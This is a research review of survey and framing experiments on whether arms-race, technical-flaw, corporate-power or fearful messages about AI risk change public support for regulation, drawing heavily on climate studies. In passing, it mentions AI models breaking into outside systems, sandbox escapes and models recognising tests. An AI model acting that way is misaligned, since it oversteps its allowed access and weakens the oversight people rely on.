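The most direct experiment is by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, randomly divided 2,000 Americans into four groups of about 500. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. The control group read nothing more, and each of the others read one further message:

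- The nationalist message argued for much more investment to stay ahead of China. It quoted an official's memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.
- The war-risk message warned that both countries might deploy military AI they didn't understand or couldn't control. It ended with Elon Musk calling competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
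- The common-humanity message gave the same warning but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but that researchers could also create AI for the good of the world.

People then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. Answers ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The published answers in *Appendix B* give these averages, leaving out people who didn't know:

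| Message | Invest in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| War risk | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Only the war-risk message had a clear effect, lowering support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe put the reduction at 27%, which makes it sound larger than it was. The share who agreed with the investment fell from 49.4% to 46.1%, or about three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose from about 14% to 20%. The 27% is probably a proportional fall in the average score, not a fall of 0.27 points, because the average fell by 0.19. The proportional fall is about 31% on the rounded figures above, and could be 27% if the researchers adjusted it in some way. Such a percentage means little on a scale that passes through zero. If the control group had averaged 0.1, for example, the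 same 0.19-point change would have been a fall of 190%.

The effect was about 0.16 standard deviations, the unit used for other experiments. Chance would produce a difference that large roughly one time in 60. The result is only suggestive, because the experiment made six comparisons, testing three messages against the control group on two statements. One in 60 would be fairly convincing for a single comparison, but the usual correction for six requires a probability of one in 120 or less.

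It is also hard to attribute the effect to the explanation of the race, because the war-risk and common-humanity messages explained the danger in identical words, and only the war-risk message, which quoted Musk, lowered support for military investment. The mention of a world war may have made the difference, or Hawking's more hopeful ending to the common-humanity message may have cancelled out the warning. The difference could also have been due to chance.

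The result for the nationalist message gives campaigners some reassurance. People who read it were slightly less keen on military investment than the control group, though the difference could easily be due to chance. But the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, which may already have had most of the effect a nationalist message can have. The experiment therefore can't show what effect talk of a race has compared with no such talk. A fifth group that read nothing about an arms race would have helped, as long as the questions didn't mention one either.

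Many people saw no conflict between the two statements. The correlation between the answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning about an arms race needs to explain the trade-off, for example by saying that military investment makes cooperation with China less likely. Their experiment is old and was about weapons, so it is limited evidence about safety rules for companies.

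### When China's lead is the price

More recent polls have measured opinion on the trade-off directly. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and another 34% thought it somewhat important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give it high importance (54% against 34%), which fits the worries about China that conservative men expressed in the Engagious groups. The gap by age was wider, with 56% of people aged 65 or over giving it high importance, compared with 26% of those under 30.

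More Americans also think China is ahead in AI (36%) than think the United States is (12%), although a third aren't sure. If opponents of regulation argue that the country is behind, many voters will therefore already agree.

Most people want both AI safety and American leadership, but choose safety if they can't have both. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling firm Change Research ran in April. When voters had to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might let China take the lead. Republicans were less keen than other voters, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, the firm had found majorities for stricter rules even if they reduced competitiveness, and also for maintaining America's lead and slowing China's progress.

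This survey is more useful to campaigners than one that only asks whether people want AI to be safe, because its question includes the opponents' best argument. But all respondents heard the same question, so the survey can't show how much mentioning China lowered support. Voters would also hear a stronger version of the argument that China might take the lead in an advertising campaign against a real bill.

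Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* tests preferences with a conjoint experiment from December 2025, in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, put either governments or companies in charge, and was either national or international. For example, one person might choose between a national, government-run plan for safety and an international, company-run plan for innovation.

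Someone who picks the first plan might like any of its three features. A conjoint experiment separates their effects by setting each feature at random. Across thousands of choices, plans that put safety first are as likely as the others to be national or government-run, so if people choose them more often, safety must be the reason. People chose safety-first plans 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first plans, roughly 56% to 44%. The preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

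People in all seven countries leaned towards safety, although in China the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, which is less encouraging for supporters of a treaty to slow the race, because it would need those two countries most.

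Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's preferences may reflect their country's competitive position. If so, Americans and Chinese people may be less willing to share control because they have more to lose. But the experiment didn't vary whether a rival country was racing, and a plan to promote innovation isn't the same as a plan to beat China. In the seven countries combined, the preference for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, where one might expect fear of a rival to be greatest.

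### Will people bear a cost that others avoid?

Talk of a race could weaken support for restraint if most people are conditional cooperators, who make sacrifices only if others do too. If they heard that other developers or countries were pressing ahead, they would decide that their own side should do the same. Researchers have tested this idea much more thoroughly on climate change than on AI, and there they have mostly found that people will support action without waiting for others.

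*Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) begins with existing polls. In a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries, an average of 79% said their side should do as much as it could about climate change even if others did less, while 21% wanted it to do no more than others. A World Bank poll in 16 countries asked people what their own country should do if the others reached a climate agreement and if they didn't. On average, 86% wanted action in both cases and 8% wanted it only if the others agreed. In the United States, the figures were 73% and 12%.

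Expected cost doesn't seem to explain the results, although people can easily be generous in a poll. In every country in the World Bank poll, people who thought action would raise energy prices were at least as likely to support it unconditionally as people who didn't.

Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans what their country should do in five situations, ranging from other countries burning much more fossil fuel to burning much less. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 when other countries kept their use the same, 64 when they made small cuts, and more than 70 when they made large ones. The average didn't fall when other countries burned more. In response to a small increase abroad, about 7% of people wanted the United States to do less, but 9% wanted it to do more to compensate.

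The participants came from an online work site and more than half were Democrats, but the pattern was similar among Republicans. It also fits the experiments by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, in which another government's unconditional pledge raised support for ambitious policy at home. If opinion on AI works the same way, campaigners would gain more support by publicising another country's restraint than they would lose from news of its recklessness.

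People can want others to join a climate agreement without refusing to act until they do. In Bechtel and Scheve's 2013 conjoint experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, some people preferred agreements with many members to agreements with few. Tingley and Tomz reanalysed the data and found that this preference was about the same whatever the agreement would cost a household.

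Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, tested both attitudes together. They asked about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States to choose between pairs of climate agreements with randomly varied features. Before choosing, some read that coal use was rising or falling in other countries. Both groups preferred agreements with more countries, and Americans particularly wanted China included.

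This information had almost no effect in China. In the United States, news that British coal use was rising made people 12 percentage points less likely to choose the most popular agreement. The researchers play this down because the chance of choosing it stayed above 75%, but 12 points is a large effect for a single piece of information. People were choosing between two agreements, so the drop doesn't show that they turned against climate action. Americans who learned that China's coal use had risen became more supportive of including China.

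In a survey experiment in China, Bernauer, Dong and colleagues also found robust support for acting on climate change without waiting for other countries (*Unilateral or Reciprocal Climate Policy?*, 2016). Stressing international commitments doesn't seem to add much support. Schaffer and Umit's *Public support for national vs. international climate change obligations* found that people in Switzerland thought only slightly better of emissions targets when they were described as international obligations.

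### What a rival gains

A race for advantage differs from sharing the cost of cutting emissions because holding back can give a rival power. If China burns more coal, an American cut in emissions still does as much good, and the coal doesn't give China power over the United States. But if American companies wait while China builds much stronger AI, their waiting might give China a military or economic advantage.

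In the earlier example of ten countries, cutting one unit of emissions gained a country £1 and cost it 50p, so it was worth doing whatever the others did. Suppose instead that a country gains 1 from slowing down AI, because accidents become less likely, but loses 3 if it falls behind a rival. If both countries slow down, each gains 1, but if only one does, it loses 2 overall. A citizen who thinks this way should support slowing down only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

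Americans surveyed by Zhang and Dafoe put the chance that the US and China could cooperate to make AI safe and aligned with human values at only 48% on average. Someone can therefore be willing to cooperate on climate change whatever other countries do, but on AI only if others cooperate too, without being inconsistent.

Hostility between countries makes a race more dangerous. In the mathematical model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is only slightly behind a very hostile rival will cut corners on safety for a chance to get ahead. If the hostility is moderate, it doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up. A campaigner who makes China sound more threatening may therefore reduce the trust needed to reach a treaty, even while strengthening the case for one.

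Treaties may also help win over conditional cooperators. Tingley and Tomz found that many people were willing to impose economic sanctions on countries that polluted heavily, especially when those countries were breaking a treaty. A message about AI could likewise include a promise of inspections and penalties for cheating. That would address the fear of being the only one to slow down, although no known experiment has tested such a promise in messages about AI.

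How much a rival gains also depends on the rule. Safety tests that delay a release by a few weeks give a rival little advantage, and they protect people at home from accidents whatever happens abroad. A long pause in developing the strongest models gives a rival much more time to catch up. The argument about China is therefore strongest against a pause that only one country adopts. The Change Research voters chose "stricter rules", which could mean either policy, so their answers aren't good evidence that a majority would accept a pause that China didn't join.

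## What climate experiments show about blaming consumers, companies or technology

Climate researchers have made several comparisons that are missing for AI. They have compared appeals to consumers with appeals for laws, and tested whether news of a technological fix makes people less willing to cut emissions. Few of their experiments vary only the stated cause of the problem, but many measure support for a specific policy.

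### Single cases and general conditions

In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed people episodic or thematic versions of television news reports. Episodic reports follow a single case, such as one poor family, while thematic reports describe general conditions, such as national trends in poverty. Viewers of the episodic reports on poverty were more inclined to hold poor people responsible for it, and viewers of the thematic reports were more inclined to hold government and society responsible.

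Hart (2011), in *One or Many?*, applied the idea to climate change by comparing episodic and thematic descriptions of its impact on polar bears. People who read the thematic version supported climate policies more strongly, but the two groups did not differ in their willingness to change their own behaviour. If the episodic version had made readers feel personally responsible, they might have been more willing to change their habits. Perhaps it focused on a single case and so made the problem look smaller.

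This is awkward for advocates of AI regulation, because the most persuasive material in the Engagious focus groups was a single case. Someone who hears only about the Hugging Face break-in might want OpenAI punished but see no need for a law covering its rivals. But Hart compared two kinds of story with each other, so an episodic story might still be better than none. An advocate could describe the break-in and then add that Anthropic's models had also gained access to outsiders' systems, to show that the problem isn't limited to one company.

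### Changing the players or the rules

*The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2022) draws a broader distinction between two ways of explaining social problems. In the i-frame, a problem comes from the weaknesses of individuals, so the remedy is to help them choose better. In the s-frame, it comes from the system in which they choose, so the remedy is to change that system through a tax, a law or a new institution.

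In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, two behavioural scientists say they were wrong in their long-held belief that society could solve many problems cheaply by working on individuals. They describe the results of this approach as "disappointingly modest" and argue that it has drawn attention away from systems. One of their examples is campaigns that play down companies' responsibility and urge people to reduce their personal carbon footprints.

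Competition between laboratories and concentrated corporate power are both s-frame (systemic) explanations of AI risk. A technical flaw fits neither the s-frame nor the i-frame (individual) well, because the fault is in a product. Advocates therefore can't use this distinction to choose an explanation of AI risk, but the experiments behind it test whether a modest remedy can displace a stronger one.

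Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Costly Distractions*, ran two experiments with 1,800 people on climate change, retirement savings and public health. Some participants learned about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, and others about taxes and mandates. Those who learned about individual policies were more likely to propose similar ones and to hold individuals rather than organisations responsible. In the second experiment, they were also more likely to donate to a group that educates individuals rather than one that seeks systemic reform, which is better evidence than their opinions. But because the experiments compared the two sets of policies with each other, it is unclear whether learning about individual policies drew people towards individual remedies or learning about taxes and mandates drew them towards systemic ones.

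An earlier series of six experiments, published in 2019, measured support for a particular law. Participants imagined that they were policymakers and decided whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could also introduce a "nudge" that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. They were free to choose both, yet the nudge usually made the tax less popular:

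| Participants and design | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for the tax with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people, tax described briefly | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people, costs of the tax spelled out | 46% | 38% |
| 402 people, costs spelled out | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people, costs spelled out, nudge about pensions instead of energy | 44% | 44% |
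| 409 people, order of the two decisions varied | 61% | 43% |
| 379 people, order varied again | 70% | 60% |

Chance could explain some of the smaller differences. But the pooled effect across the environmental experiments was 0.30 standard deviations, about twice the effect of the pessimistic statement about jobs that Battiston and colleagues tested. Among graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, the effect was about 17 percentage points. The pension nudge made no difference, so people weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

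The researchers think a nudge offers false hope of solving the problem without much cost. In the final experiment, support for the tax was 72% among participants who read that the nudge would have only a small effect, compared with 60% without that information. Telling people that the tax revenue could reduce other taxes had a similar effect. Neither statement significantly reduced support for the nudge, so advocates can apparently welcome a small measure as long as they tell people how small its effect is.

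In the second and third rows of the table, stating the tax's cost lowered support by about 26 points, while offering the nudge lowered it by about eight. Opponents who describe what a law would cost could reduce support by far more than a campaigner gains by choosing one explanation of the problem over another.

Drawing attention to individual climate action doesn't always reduce support for government policy. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment with 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students and another with about 625 members of the Australian public. Participants rated the effectiveness of several climate policies. In the second experiment, one group saw eight policies aimed at individuals, another saw eight systemic policies, and a control group took a science quiz. The groups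 did not differ significantly in their support for government policy, their belief in the need for systemic change or how much responsibility they gave to government.

The second experiment had about 208 people in each group, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.27 standard deviations, so it would probably have found one as large as 0.30. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that Australians and Iranians may be less prone than Americans to see the two kinds of policy as competing. Their participants also rated a list of policies, whereas those in the carbon tax experiments decided whether to introduce an easy remedy and a costly one. Perhaps hearing about personal action lowers support for a law only slightly unless people have to decide on that law with an easier option in front of them. That would fit both sets of results, though no experiment has compared the two tasks.

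### Telling people to change their habits

Advice about personal behaviour can also annoy recipients. In *Don't Tell Me What to Do*, Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020) showed messages to 1,915 people recruited online. The messages recommended either voluntary changes in behaviour or new laws, and came from either a "climate scientist" or an unnamed source. Whatever the source, recommendations to change behaviour made people less willing to reduce their own emissions or support candidates who favour climate action. They also reduced trust in climate scientists.

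Psychologists call this kind of resistance reactance. According to the University of Hamburg's *When communication meets reactance*, a 2026 study by Bilfinger and colleagues found that people see appeals to change their own behaviour as a greater threat to their freedom than messages about political measures. They respond with anger and look for reasons the message is wrong.

But a political measure can threaten people's freedom too. Mother Jones (2026) reported on a survey of more than 3,000 Germans in which even people who cared about climate change reacted badly to mandates to change how they live, such as bans on driving in city centres. Resistance may depend on whether a proposal restricts the listener, which an s-frame law can do as easily as an i-frame leaflet. Compulsory tests for AI developers restrict companies, so they should provoke less resistance than a driving ban. A rule that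 took away a chatbot people use every day might provoke more.

### Blaming fossil-fuel companies

There is little good randomised evidence on messages that blame fossil-fuel companies, although campaigners have used them for years. Truthout reported that conservatives could be persuaded to blame the oil industry once they learned what Exxon knew. Exxon knew about climate change by 1977, more than a decade before most of the public heard of it, and for decades would not admit this openly. Blaming a company does not necessarily lead people to support a law, since they could be angry with Exxon and still oppose a carbon tax that they would have to pay.

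The Exxon message also relies on evidence that the company concealed what it knew. This is hard to apply to AI, because the heads of several leading companies have publicly warned of the danger. A campaigner would have to accuse them of something else, such as continuing to build what they say is dangerous.

Companies also respond to accusations. Researchers at George Mason University reviewed 64 studies, published between 1988 and 2025, of the fossil-fuel industry's communication. The industry's strategies included stressing jobs and energy security and promoting optimism about technology. The researchers concluded that "remarkably little" is known about how these messages affect trust and support for climate policy. Even a convincing test of an accusation's effect would therefore not show how much of that effect remains after the company replies.

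One experiment suggests that dislike of large companies can reduce support for regulation. In a nationally representative survey, some people read that large firms adapt easily to climate rules while small firms struggle. Others read that the burden depends on how much a firm pollutes, and a control group read neither account. People who read about firm size supported climate regulation significantly less than either of the other groups. The researchers concluded that the message led people who disliked big corporations to oppose climate action, because they saw the rules as benefiting those firms.

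Advocates who blame AI risk on concentrated power tend to assume that anger at companies becomes support for rules. Given this result, it may do so only if people believe the rules will hurt the companies, and opponents of AI regulation already argue that they won't. When David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, he made much the same argument that lowered support in the climate experiment.

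### Learning of a technological remedy

The closest climate parallel to the technical-flaw frame is a message that engineers may be able to repair the damage. Critics of such messages worry about moral hazard, where people who expect a technological remedy see less need to cut emissions. News of technical repairs to AI might similarly make a law seem unnecessary.

Evidence on whether learning about technological fixes weakens support for cutting emissions has been mixed from early on. In 2016, one study found that Germans who learned about a plan to cool the planet with airborne particles became willing to pay more for carbon offsets, which fund emission cuts elsewhere. A British study that year found that similar information had no significant effect on willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy. In a 2017 American experiment, 984 adults read about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the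 air. Those who read about machines that capture carbon, or about carbon removal in general, saw climate change as less threatening, and people who saw less threat gave less support to policies for cutting emissions. The researchers therefore calculated that the information had reduced support indirectly. But random assignment doesn't establish that feeling less threatened caused the lower support, since people who feel less threatened may differ in other ways. In some cases, the information also increased support directly, which partly offset the indirect loss. Reading about planting forests had no such indirect effect, and it raised support among conservatives.

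In 2019 another American experiment tested different descriptions of geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to limit warming. One text presented it as a major solution and suggested that "we wouldn't have to do much more". People who read this text worried less about climate change and gave less support to cutting emissions. A text describing geoengineering as disastrous also reduced support. A moderate text, which called it a small part of the answer, was much less likely to have this effect.

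Later researchers have mostly found little harm. Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found that discussing carbon removal did not limit support for climate policy, the University of Michigan's Ford School reported in 2022. An experiment that reached about 340,000 people on Facebook found little sign that mentioning carbon removal or solar geoengineering changed support for an environmental charity, except when the messengers or descriptions were extreme. In a laboratory game, players who could use solar geoengineering invested more in cutting emissions, on average.

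The most careful recent test surveyed 2,509 Americans in April 2024. The researchers committed to their methods of analysis in advance, and a University of Chicago climate engineering programme paid part of the cost. Everyone read about how emissions cause warming. One group then read a balanced account of a proposal to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, another read about the need to cut emissions, a third read both, and a control group read neither. Participants then rated eight policies, including a carbon tax and tougher fuel standards.

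None of the messages significantly changed support for these policies. Reading both raised support by an estimated 0.05 standard deviations (95% interval roughly −0.01 to 0.12), so a noticeable fall is unlikely. The account of the spraying proposal made people less confident, by 0.14 standard deviations, that technology could solve global warming without large cuts in emissions, which suggests that learning about a risky remedy made the problem look harder.

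The way a message describes the remedy may matter more than whether it mentions one. If an AI company announces a fall in sandbox escapes and implies that the problem is nearly solved, its message resembles the optimistic geoengineering text. An advocate can cite the same fall as partial progress and add that models increasingly identify situations as possible tests. The climate results suggest that this balanced version would do little harm to support for a law, but they don't suggest that it would raise support much.

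The parallel is imperfect, because geoengineering would be done in addition to emission cuts, whereas repairing an AI model removes some of the danger that the law is meant to control. It may be more reasonable to want less regulation after a successful repair than after hearing about an untested plan to dim the sun. People might also trust engineers to repair their own product more than they trust anyone to manage the atmosphere.

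### Whether reframing does anything

Many communication researchers once hoped that the right description of climate change would win over people unmoved by the usual warnings. McCright et al. (2016) quote the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet, who wrote in 2009 that reframing the issue could generate the public engagement that policy requires if people heard the new message repeatedly and from a variety of trusted sources.

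Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. In two experiments, they randomly assigned 1,664 Americans to texts that justified climate policy as a way to reduce climate risks, help the economy, build better communities or protect health. They then measured support for policy and willingness to change personal behaviour or act as an environmentally minded citizen. None of the alternatives had a consistent or significant advantage over the usual argument about risk, even among sceptics.

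Bernauer and McGrath give two main reasons why framing has little effect. People have already heard so many competing claims about climate change that one more text adds little, and their views depend heavily on things a text can't change, such as ideology and income. Bernauer and McGrath also suspect that researchers who find no effect often don't publish, which makes framing look more powerful than it is. They advise continuing to talk about climate risk, since new messages take money and attention and might crowd out a familiar argument.

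Their experiments could easily have missed a small effect. If about 240 people read each text, a plausible guess for two experiments with three or four texts each, they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.26 standard deviations or larger. Successful climate messages often have much smaller effects. Rode et al. (2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants on messages about the scientific consensus and found an average effect on climate attitudes of 0.09 standard deviations, which would take about 1,900 people per group to detect reliably. Rode et al. also found little evidence that the messages backfired among conservatives.

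In their texts, Bernauer and McGrath also varied the benefits of a policy but not the cause of climate change. Their result is therefore a reason to expect little from any short text, but only indirect evidence about explanations that blame different people.

The Common Cause Foundation's *Is reframing climate change a waste of time?* argues that everyday experience of public services such as universal healthcare shapes support for climate policy more than messages about the climate do. People who are used to sharing the cost of a common good may accept another such cost without asking how they will benefit. If this is right, a single text in a survey is a poor test of framing, because values form over years. But the argument is hard to test, and it offers little help to a campaigner with a vote approaching.

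Later, larger studies found that some messages work, within limits. ScienceUpFirst, a project against misinformation, describes an experiment in which 13,000 Americans read prominent climate messages. The messages could shift beliefs, especially when they stressed the scientific consensus and warned readers about fake debates, but they did not increase donations. Fang and Innocenti (2024), in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, tested videos in a survey experiment with 2,688 Americans. Some videos corrected mistaken ideas about how others view climate action, and others explained how a carbon tax that returns its revenue to the public would work. Support rose at first, then fell back within several months.

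In surveys of 40,000 people in 20 countries, videos that explained how climate policies work raised support for them, while videos that only described the effects of climate change did not. People wanted to know whether a policy would reduce emissions and how it would affect poorer households and their own. Most debate about framing AI risk is about how to describe the danger. These results suggest that a one-minute explanation of how an audit law works might raise support for it more than a better account of why laboratories take risks.

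### What carries over to AI

Partisan history is the most obvious reason for caution in applying climate results to AI. American politicians have argued about climate change for decades, and many voters can tell which party a climate message comes from before they consider its content. Opinion on AI is less divided by party. Democrats are more worried than Republicans about the speed of development, but the two parties' voters barely differed on an off switch for the most powerful systems. Framing might therefore change opinions more on AI than on climate.

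*Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* describes an experiment with 2,000 American voters on a technology that few people know much about. The descriptions presented geoengineering as an addition to emission cuts, a substitute for them or a moral hazard, and came from sources in different parties. Whether the source belonged to the voter's own party strongly influenced trust and support, outweighing any effect of the description. If one party's leaders adopt AI regulation as their cause, the messenger could quickly come to matter more than whether the message blames a technical flaw or a coordination failure.

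Familiarity, like partisan history, is a reason why null results from climate research may understate the effect of a first explanation of AI risk. Bernauer and McGrath expected framing to work best on people who know little about an issue or have mixed feelings about it, and most of the Engagious participants had never heard of the Hugging Face break-in. The climate results are probably a better guide to the effect of later explanations, after people have heard the arguments on both sides.

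The results about personal behaviour apply least to AI. Environmental campaigners have asked people to fly less and eat less meat, but hardly anyone tells voters that catastrophic AI risk is their fault for using a chatbot. Advocates of AI regulation can mostly avoid the resistance that Palm and colleagues found by not asking consumers to change their behaviour. However, the FrameWorks Institute found that people tend to blame harm from AI on whoever misuses it, so a story about one criminal with a chatbot might lead people to blame the individual, as Iyengar's episodic reports did with poverty.

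The idea that an easy remedy can displace a burdensome one is more relevant, even though companies carry out the easy remedy for AI. A voluntary promise to test models resembles the renewable energy nudge because it places little burden on the public and lets people feel that someone is dealing with the problem. Support for a compulsory system might fall if voters hear about the promise first. The effect should be weaker for rules that place almost no burden on voters, since people in the carbon tax experiments seem to have wanted to avoid a painful tax. It could be stronger for a long slowdown that delays new medicines or raises prices.

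The experiment on firm size may carry over best, because its argument is already part of the debate about AI. Large laboratories can afford audits more easily than start-ups, and several have asked for rules. An advocate who blames powerful companies would do well to propose a law that places its heaviest duties on the largest developers, and to say so in the same message.

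## Which descriptions breed fatalism, and which lead to action?

A voter can support a law on AI and do nothing to get it passed, perhaps because she thinks it would make no difference. Fear alone doesn't have this effect, and neither does pessimism. Fear is an emotion, pessimism is the expectation of a bad outcome, and fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Suppose three people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe with and without a strong law:

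| | Without the law | With the law | Difference the law makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Pessimistic fatalist | 40% | 40% | None |
| Optimistic fatalist | 1% | 1% | None |

The pessimist has a strong reason to campaign for the law. The two fatalists have none, even the one who is frightened. Pollsters who ask only how likely a catastrophe is can't distinguish the pessimist from the pessimistic fatalist. The FrameWorks Institute asked about efficacy separately, but its published appendix leaves out the answers.

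Even people who are pessimistic about AI may not act if they think Congress will never pass a law to regulate it. Researchers therefore divide efficacy, the belief that action works, into several parts. *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs* separates response efficacy, the belief that a measure would solve the problem, from internal efficacy, people's confidence that they understand politics well enough to take part, and external efficacy, their trust that government will respond. *Social movements and collective behavior*, a review of psychological research, adds collective efficacy. According to the review, people who think action will work are much more likely to take part, though some may have come to think so by taking part.

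### Threat and efficacy

Communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why frightening messages sometimes persuade people and sometimes backfire. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two judgments people make when they hear about a danger. They first consider how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message. Otherwise, they consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.

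People who think they can avert a danger try to control it, for example by using sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. Those who think they can't try to control their fear instead, and may avoid the subject, deny the danger or dismiss the message as manipulation. In both cases, the size of the threat determines how strongly they respond.

Witte calls the point at which perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy the critical point. Suppose someone rates both from 0 to 10 and gives efficacy a 6. As her threat rating rises from 2 to 5, she becomes more willing to act. At 7 she gives up, and telling her more about the danger will make things worse. To make her willing to act again, a campaigner has to persuade her to rate the remedy's efficacy above 7.

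People won't use a good remedy if they don't feel threatened. In 1988 American health officials advised about 80 million households to test for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded because they didn't think their own homes were at risk. After the Chernobyl disaster, European authorities made the opposite mistake by assuring a frightened public that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, about 11% of people wanted information on the risk of an accident, while another 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened.

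Witte suggests that people feel both threatened and powerless when a danger is dreadful and poorly understood, and gives nuclear accidents and DNA technology as examples. Advanced AI seems to belong in the same group.

The model fits politics less well than health. Sunscreen protects the person who uses it, but one voter can't make AI safe. Witte also counts angry protests by people living near a reactor as a way of controlling fear, whereas a campaigner would call them mobilisation. Evidence for the model is also mixed. Lucy Popova's 2012 review of the research found that its propositions lacked clear empirical support. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which critics say frightening messages make people defensive and rarely work, while supporters say they improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

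### How each explanation could discourage people

The coordination-failure frame could leave people feeling threatened and powerless. If they hear that any company that slows down will be overtaken, and that China may overtake the United States, they could conclude that nobody is able to stop. But the same explanation can make a law look effective. In the earlier example of two laboratories, a large enough penalty made both careful. A campaigner who describes the race without the penalty leaves out the reason to think a law could work.

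Describing AI risk as a technical flaw could discourage action by making people either complacent or fatalistic. If people think experts are already repairing the flaw, they will feel less threatened and may ignore the message. If they hear that even the makers can't fully explain how their models work, they may decide that no law could help. Telling people more about the danger might therefore motivate those who are complacent but discourage those who are fatalistic.

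*Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk*, an essay that applies Witte's model to AI, responds to the second group. American lawmakers regulated railways and electricity without mastering the engineering, because the harms were visible, the industries had central points of control, and expert agencies could learn over time. Lawmakers were less successful with complex financial products and internet platforms, partly because the harms were harder to see. These examples suggest that lawmakers can regulate AI without knowing how a model works, but the essay has no data on whether the examples reassure anyone.

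Blaming concentrated power gives people someone to make demands of, but they may also believe that billionaires control the politicians. In Diffusion's focus groups, people who blamed the powerful tended to sound less resigned than those who blamed machines.

No known study has measured whether describing AI risk as a coordination failure makes people fatalistic, or more fatalistic than describing it as a technical flaw. Research on climate change gives some reason to doubt that it does. Americans in Tingley and Tomz's survey did not want their country to do less when others burned more fossil fuel, although a fatalist might have seen no point in continuing its efforts. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work suggesting that people can feel helpless when they hear climate change described as a problem for individuals.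 An explanation that points to the whole system might therefore make some people feel less helpless.

### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* comes closest to testing whether Witte's ideas apply to catastrophic AI risk. Johanna Roniger, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or if it got out of control. One described only the risks, another highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

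The fearful article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of people who read the fearful article gave the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. The fearful article's readers were about a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating.

All three articles significantly raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant, and the groups were too small to detect a modest difference reliably. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a warning can raise support for regulation, but weak evidence that a hopeful warning raises it more than a fearful one.

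The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt more afraid after reading were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to. Perhaps news of promising safety work makes an agency look useful and a pause look unnecessary. If so, a campaigner's tone should depend on whether she wants an agency or a pause. But people who become hopeful after reading may differ from others in many ways, so their feelings may not explain their answers.

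Part of this fits Witte's model. The hopeful article seems to have won support partly because its readers thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. But the fearful article didn't backfire, though the model might predict that a text covering only the danger would. One reason may be that the survey question described an agency, which gave readers the remedy the article had left out. People who see a frightening video outside a survey don't get such a question afterwards.

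Roniger noticed that Republicans already thought the risk was higher but supported regulation less. Someone can be frightened of AI and still think a federal agency would be useless or harmful.

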